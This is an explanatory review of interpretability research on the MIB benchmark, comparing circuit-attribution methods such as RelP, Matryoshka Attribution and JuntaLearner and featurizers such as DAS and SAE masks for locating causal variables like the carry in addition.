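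In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the ordinary gradients in MIB's attribution methods with RelP and reported that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark. Eight months later, *Matryoshka*, a paper with the same first author, reported much weaker results for RelP on node circuits, where its average CPR was 0.72, compared with 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten steps.

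RelP holds the attention weights constant, which may be part of the problem. A component can help just by changing where a later head attends, and RelP ignores that effect. When *Matryoshka* let gradients flow through the attention weights again, CPR on IOI rose from 0.25 to 1.41 on GPT-2 Small and from 0.64 to 1.57 on Gemma. But it stayed at 0.25 on Qwen and fell from 1.11 to 0.41 on Llama, so this change alone is not a reliable fix. Two related methods that treat attention differently, AttnLRP and GIM, averaged 1.32 and 1.31, about the same as integrated gradients.

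### Matryoshka Attribution

Matryoshka Attribution trains a single ranking to work at every circuit size. Each component begins with a score of 0, and each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random circuit size, k, and a pair of prompts.
2. Turn each score into a weight, sigmoid(score + c), with c set so that the weights add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's output replaced by a blend: weight × its own output + (1 − weight) × its counterfactual output.
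4. Calculate m, and adjust the scores in the direction that increases it.

If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. A larger k raises every weight but never changes their order, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. The value of k sets the circuit size directly, whereas other mask-learning methods need a penalty to keep circuits small and usually a separate training run for each size.

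Arora and colleagues prove that, after one step of plain gradient descent, the method's scores are on average a version of integrated gradients that gives the most weight to the middle of the path. Later steps differ because the model is running with a partly formed circuit, so a component's score depends on which other components already rank highly.

When the team published in September 2026, the edge version ranked first on MIB's public leaderboard, which scores entries on the private test set. Its average CPR was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and it led on every model-task pair by 46% to 343%. It used an ordinary amount of compute, at 5,000 backward passes per task, compared with 500 to 5,000 for EAP-IG-inputs.

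Rankings learned on one task can also work on others. On Llama, node rankings learned from subtraction worked well on separate addition and month-arithmetic tasks. Two attention heads that earlier research had linked to arithmetic ranked high in them.

### How much of the lead is overshoot

CPR cannot exceed 1 unless faithfulness does, so at least 4.6 of the 5.6 must come from faithfulness above 1. On IOI with GPT-2 Small, the edge version's CPR was 10.59 on the validation data. Averaged over circuit sizes, the logit difference between the right and wrong names was about ten times as large in its circuits as in the full model.

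In October 2026, *Slaying the Hydra* examined the Matryoshka circuits more closely while testing its own method, JuntaLearner. JuntaLearner repeatedly draws sets of components, patches each set, and learns which sets reduce task performance the most. The sets start large, to catch components that matter only in combination, and shrink during training.

The team compared node circuits from Matryoshka and JuntaLearner on MIB's public test set. They split the area under each faithfulness curve into the parts below and above 1, and most of Matryoshka's CPR lead came from the part above. JuntaLearner did better on CMD. Its 1 − CMD scores over the twelve model-task pairs summed to 9.1, compared with 1.0 for Matryoshka, so the average CMDs were about 0.24 and 0.92. Random rankings get about 0.73, so by this measure the Matryoshka circuits resembled the full model less than random ones did.

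This comparison somewhat disadvantages Matryoshka because these circuits were trained to make m as large as possible, when they could have been trained with a loss that penalizes differences from the full model. *Hydra* also ran JuntaLearner only once per pair and tested a rival's node circuits, not the edge circuits on the leaderboard. It did find one advantage for Matryoshka, whose average faithfulness rose earlier as circuits grew. Matryoshka therefore scored higher on CRS, which ignores overshoot.

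Results on *Matryoshka*'s own compactness measure, which also gives no credit for overshoot, support much of the criticism. The table shows averages over the twelve pairs on the validation data.

| Ranking | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes: integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Nodes: Matryoshka with learning switched off | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Nodes: Matryoshka | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| Edges: EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.93 |
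| Edges: Matryoshka | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Edges: Matryoshka with a simpler optimizer | 6.36 | 0.93 |

Learning raises CPR for nodes by more than half, but compactness by only 0.01. For edges, the standard version scores lower on compactness than EAP-IG-inputs, and a version trained with plain gradient descent only matches it. Matryoshka is much better at finding components that strengthen the right answer, but hardly better, if at all, at finding small circuits that produce it.

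The same pattern appears when the team extends MIB to single neurons inside Llama's MLP blocks. On eight grammar and arithmetic tasks, Matryoshka has a higher average CPR than integrated gradients (6.2 against 1.5), but integrated gradients has higher compactness (0.60 against 0.56). Choosing small circuit sizes more often during training raises Matryoshka's compactness to about 0.61 but lowers its CPR.

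### Does the 2025 finding still hold?

Mueller and colleagues concluded that attribution and mask-learning methods were the best ways to find circuits. That still holds, but the order of methods within the two families depends heavily on the score. UGS, the only mask-learning method among the 2025 baselines, made its family look weaker on CPR than it was. *Matryoshka* reports an average CPR of 2.53 for edge pruning, a method published in 2024. This is well above EAP-IG-inputs, but edge pruning's compactness is only 0.56.

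EAP-IG-inputs is still a sensible first choice for finding a small edge circuit or one that behaves like the full model. Matryoshka Attribution is better for finding the components that contribute most to the right answer. On IOI and arithmetic, the best CMDs were 0.03 or lower in 2025, which leaves little room for improvement. Llama on the multiple-choice tasks is the harder test for new methods, since the best baselines there had CMDs of 0.09 to 0.18.

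## Finding where a model stores a concept

Every entry in MIB's causal variable track depends on a guess about how a model solves a task. The guess may be wrong, so a low score can mean either that the method is poor or that the model never computes the proposed quantity.

### The test

The worked example in *MIB* is the sum 17 + 25. The guess is that the model adds the way children learn to at school:

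- carry = 1 if the units digits add up to more than 9, otherwise 0
- last digit of the answer = last digit of the units digits' sum
- remaining digits of the answer = sum of the tens digits + carry

An algorithm written this way, as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one, is a causal model. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the counterfactual, 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If we keep 17 + 25 but set the carry to 0, the algorithm outputs 32.

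The researcher then tries to make the same change inside the language model:

1. Run the model on "30+47=" and save the hidden vector at a chosen layer and token.
2. Pass this vector through a featurizer, an invertible map from the hidden vector to a new set of dimensions called features. Save the values of the features that supposedly hold the carry.
3. Run the model on "17+25=", pass its vector from the same place through the featurizer, and overwrite those features with the saved values.
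4. Turn the features back into a hidden vector, let the model finish, and check whether it answers 32.

The alignment is the researcher's choice of which features, at which layer and token, represent the variable. An answer of 42 would mean the patch had no effect, and 77 would mean it carried over the whole counterfactual answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs on which the patched model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Mueller and colleagues exclude pairs in which the model gets either prompt wrong, so IIA gives no information about how the model makes mistakes.

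If every such intervention gives matching answers, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory and compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, where a huge number of small quantities interact. Researchers hope to describe such a system accurately with a few larger variables.

### The other variables

In the multiple-choice tasks, the hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the original prompt labels its options A to D and the fourth is right, while the counterfactual labels them P to S and the second is right. Patching in the position from the counterfactual should make the model answer "B", the second letter in the original prompt. Patching in the answer letter from the counterfactual should make it answer "Q".

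In RAVEL, each variable is one attribute of a city. Patching an attribute should change the model's answer on the half of the test prompts that are about that attribute, but not on the other half, which are about a different one.

The IOI baselines cover only four attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which carry the position and identity of the repeated name. The IOI algorithm predicts the difference between two logits, so MIB uses mean squared error as the score, where lower is better.

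### How the methods choose features

The simplest baseline swaps the whole hidden vector. Three others use a learned mask (DBM), which gives each feature a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its counterfactual value to patch in. Training adjusts the mask so that the patched model's answers match the algorithm's, and gradually pushes each number towards 0 or 1. Mueller and colleagues apply masks to three kinds of features:

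- neurons, which in MIB are the hidden vector's own dimensions
- principal components, which are the directions along which a set of hidden vectors varies most
- the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained without labels to rewrite each vector as a few active features from a large set.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions in the hidden vector instead of a mask. It adjusts these directions until swapping the values along them produces the algorithm's answers. Mueller and colleagues use 16 directions for the carry and the answer position, an eighth of the vector's dimensions for RAVEL, and half of the dimensions for the answer letter.

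The masks and DAS both train with the algorithm's predictions as labels. A mask uses these labels only to choose among existing features, whereas DAS uses them to create features. Mueller and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that DAS does best, and call it a "skyline" for comparing methods that find features without supervision.

### Results

Mueller and colleagues try a few hand-picked tokens at each layer and keep the best one. The table shows the average IIA across layers as a percentage, with the best layer in brackets.

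| Method | Answer position, ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | Answer letter, ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | Continent, RAVEL, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 88 (94) | 75 (83) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Mask on neurons | 63 (80) | 82 (99) | 68 (80) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Mask on principal components | 64 (81) | 78 (98) | 62 (74) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Mask on SAE features | 54 (70) | 70 (89) | 64 (72) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
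| Whole vector | 43 (74) | 63 (100) | 53 (62) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

Mueller and colleagues ran all five methods on 16 combinations of model and variable. Across these combinations, the layer averages are 71.5 for DAS, 64.4 for neurons, 57.5 for SAE features, 57.3 for principal components and 50.1 for the whole vector.

DAS has the highest layer average in every combination except Gemma-2's carry, where no method does well. It loses more often at the best layer, mainly on the answer letter. These losses matter little because swapping the whole vector at the last layer and last token always gives the counterfactual's letter. The model is about to output the letter at that point, so a score of 100 there doesn't show how the model stores it earlier on. DAS has the advantage of being able to separate the letter from the answer position at nearly every layer. On IOI, its lead over neurons is clear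 for the name's identity (an error of 2.08 against 2.35) but negligible for its position (2.20 against 2.22).

### Are SAE features really no better than neurons?

Averaged across layers, SAE features score below neurons in all 16 combinations, by about 7 points on average. The gap is 6 to 14 points on the multiple-choice tasks and only 1 to 4 on RAVEL. At the best layer, SAE features beat neurons in three combinations, each by one point. "No better than neurons" is therefore a fair, even generous, summary. On RAVEL, though, SAE features score 1 to 3 points above principal components for every attribute, so Mueller and colleagues go too far when they write that SAE features are the worst option across the board, apart from the whole vector.

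The comparison covers two public SAE collections, GemmaScope and LlamaScope, and one way of selecting features. An SAE has many more features than the hidden vector has dimensions, so its mask has more parameters to fit with the same examples. This could hurt results on MCQA, which has 110 training examples, but the gaps are just as large on ARC Easy, which has about 20 times as many.

A more serious limitation is the SAE's reconstruction error. An SAE never rebuilds a vector perfectly, so we can write

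hidden vector = vector rebuilt from the SAE features + error.

MIB's patches change the SAE features but keep the reconstruction error from the original prompt. If part of a concept is in that error, patching the features can't change that part. The answer-letter scores suggest that this may limit SAE features. If the error didn't matter, a mask that selected every SAE feature at the last layer would have the same effect as swapping the whole vector, and so score 100. On ARC Easy with Gemma-2, SAE features reach only 89 at their best layer, compared with 99 for neurons. The mask may also have trained poorly. Swapping all the SAE features without a mask would help separate the two explanations.

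### The wider debate about SAEs

Mueller and colleagues point out that their finding agrees with *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests two other uses of features, detecting whether a text contains a concept and steering a model. Steering means changing the model's activations so that it writes about the concept. Simple baselines beat SAEs at both tasks. Prompting the model to include a concept and fine-tuning it both worked better than steering with an SAE feature.

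In a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that poor feature selection had limited SAEs' performance. They matched SAE features to user-assigned topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, then kept the features that scored well on a measure of steering ability. They also set the steering strength separately for each feature, where *AxBench* had used one strength for all. With these changes, SAE steering performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but still worse than prompting. Their method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so it favours concepts that the SAE represents well. The rebuttal also applies less to MIB, whose masks already use supervision to select SAE features.

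Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results but argue that they concern only known concepts, as in detection and steering, where the researcher names the concept in advance. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. They describe a study that trained an SAE on news headlines and picked out the features that predicted how much engagement a headline got. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, and raters found them more helpful. An unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work because researchers can check the concept directly once they have a name for it.

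This argument fits MIB well. Every variable in the benchmark comes from an algorithm that a researcher wrote down beforehand, and Mueller and colleagues limit their conclusion to "known causal variables". But the argument doesn't make SAEs any better at the task MIB tests. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider work on known concepts more important, and report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority after the negative results.

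Arora and colleagues raise a different challenge to SAEs in their January 2026 paper on the neuron basis, which compares neurons with SAE features as building blocks for circuits. They use "neuron" in the narrower sense of a value inside an MLP block. Earlier circuit studies had compared SAE features with the MLP's output, which comes after one more matrix multiplication. On four sets of subject-verb agreement prompts with Llama-3.1, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits built from dimensions of the MLP's output. When they used RelP to choose the components, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and the SAE circuits were no smaller.

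In MIB, SAE features do worse than neurons that should be a weak baseline, mostly dimensions of the residual stream. In the circuit study, SAE features only match a stronger kind, MLP neurons. One result doesn't imply the other, because a good set of parts for a circuit may not isolate a single variable such as the carry. Still, together they make MLP neurons an obvious baseline to try in the causal variable track.

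### Why nobody found the carry

The track's methods fail most clearly at locating the carry. Half of the test pairs are matched, with different carries but the same tens digits, and the other half are random. A patch that did nothing would score about 25%, because it would be wrong on every matched pair and right on about half the random ones. Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma-2's results as being at chance and Llama's as showing only faint signs of success.

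Llama seemed to store the carry at the last token in its middle layers when tested only on the matched pairs. One such pair is 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Forcing the carry to 0 in the first sum changes its answer from 92 to 82, which is also the answer to the second sum. A patch that copies the tens digit of the second answer, or even the whole answer, therefore passes the test even if it doesn't copy the carry.

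Testing on random pairs reveals the mistake. Copying the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32, while copying the tens digit should change it to 72. The patch no longer seemed to work on random pairs, so it had probably been copying the tens digit rather than the carry.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form that their baselines cannot isolate. The first explanation is plausible given a study, described by Peng and colleagues, of how another language model adds 36 and 59. The study found one feature for a units digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus 50, which together give 95. A model that adds this way may never represent a carry separately. The difference between Llama and Gemma-2 probably comes from how they split numbers, since only Llama treats a two-digit number as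 one token.

### More flexible featurizers

One team, Hirlimann's, entered the causal variable track of the BlackboxNLP shared task. It extended DAS in two ways. The "orthogonal" version passes the features through tanh, a function that squashes large values, and the "non-linear" version also adds a small neural network.

| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, RAVEL, Llama | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
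| Country, RAVEL, Llama | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, RAVEL, Llama | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Answer position, MCQA, Qwen | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Carry, Llama | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | No entry |

The gains on RAVEL are large, and the simpler version does at least as well there as the more flexible one. The simpler version does not improve on DAS for the carry, but the team didn't enter the more flexible one for that task, so the model may still represent the carry non-linearly. Arad and colleagues call for more controls to show that such featurizers find variables already in the model rather than learning their own.

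Their concern comes from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a featurizer with no limit on its complexity can align any algorithm with any neural network. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, and that every possible output can be produced by some hidden vector. The featurizer can then act like a lookup table. The features it receives identify both prompts, so it can return whatever vector makes the model give the answer the algorithm predicts.

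They also showed that this can happen in practice. They trained non-linear featurizers on IOI, using an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names, and reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing about names or sentences. In a 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible featurizer had a nearly perfect score throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear featurizers like DAS came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

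Linear methods are safer for this reason, but Sutter and colleagues found that a linear featurizer's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the featurizer had also learned part of the answer. Using only linear featurizers also assumes that models store concepts linearly, which appears to be false for some concepts.

MIB's carry results are some evidence that DAS and its tanh version can't find a variable just because they were trained to, whether or not the model stores it. If they could, they should have found a carry, and neither did. But this is only one variable, and the result doesn't apply to the more flexible featurizer.

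Several controls would give stronger evidence:

- Test on names or cities that never occur in training. The featurizers in Sutter and colleagues' IOI experiment failed when the test names were new. MIB's private IOI set already has new names, but Hirlimann's team didn't enter that task.
- Train the same featurizer on a copy of the model with random weights. A high score there would show that the featurizer is doing the work.
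- Train it to find a meaningless variable, such as a continent assigned to each city at random. Researchers who train classifiers on hidden vectors use similar tests to measure how much a classifier can memorise.
- Report IIA for featurizers of increasing complexity, so that readers can see how much flexibility a given score required.

Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. The random-weights test would be especially informative for the RAVEL entry. If a featurizer trained on a Llama with random weights also scored near 84 on continents, the original score would not be evidence that Llama stores a city's continent where the featurizer found it.
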